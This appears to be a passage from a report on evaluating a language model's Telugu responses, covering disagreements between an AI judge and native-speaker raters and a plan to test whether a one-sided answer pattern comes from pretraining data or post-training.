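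The scoring should be checked first, because human reviewers and the AI judge disagreed on 15.0 per cent of Telugu responses in the joint test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found a similar problem with a newer judge. A native speaker rejected 68 of the judge's 320 Telugu labels, and in all 68 the judge had recorded a refusal where the speaker saw the model comply. The clause allows only 30 failures in 1,000, so errors on this scale could decide the result, and people who speak the language should score the answers. Four prompts caused 46 of the 68 disagreements, so rewriting a few bad questions may also help.

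If the 82 per cent figure holds after the answers are rescored and the questions reworded, the developer should test the base model, using a format that suits a model without post-training. If the base model favours the parent, say, 55 per cent of the time, then post-training caused most of the shift, and the developer should look for one-sided examples in the Telugu conversations used for post-training. Copyright would be an unlikely explanation unless it had also affected those examples.

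Suppose instead that the base model is already at 81 per cent. The token table might then show that Model E's Telugu text is mostly old books and official documents, with hardly any recent journalism. That would make the lack of newspapers a plausible but unproven cause. The developer could test this by licensing some newspapers and training two small models, one with them and one without. If licensing the texts for the full model is too expensive, the developer could add more varied advice to post-training instead. Either remedy might change the model's answers in other languages, so the tester would also have to repeat the English and Japanese tests.
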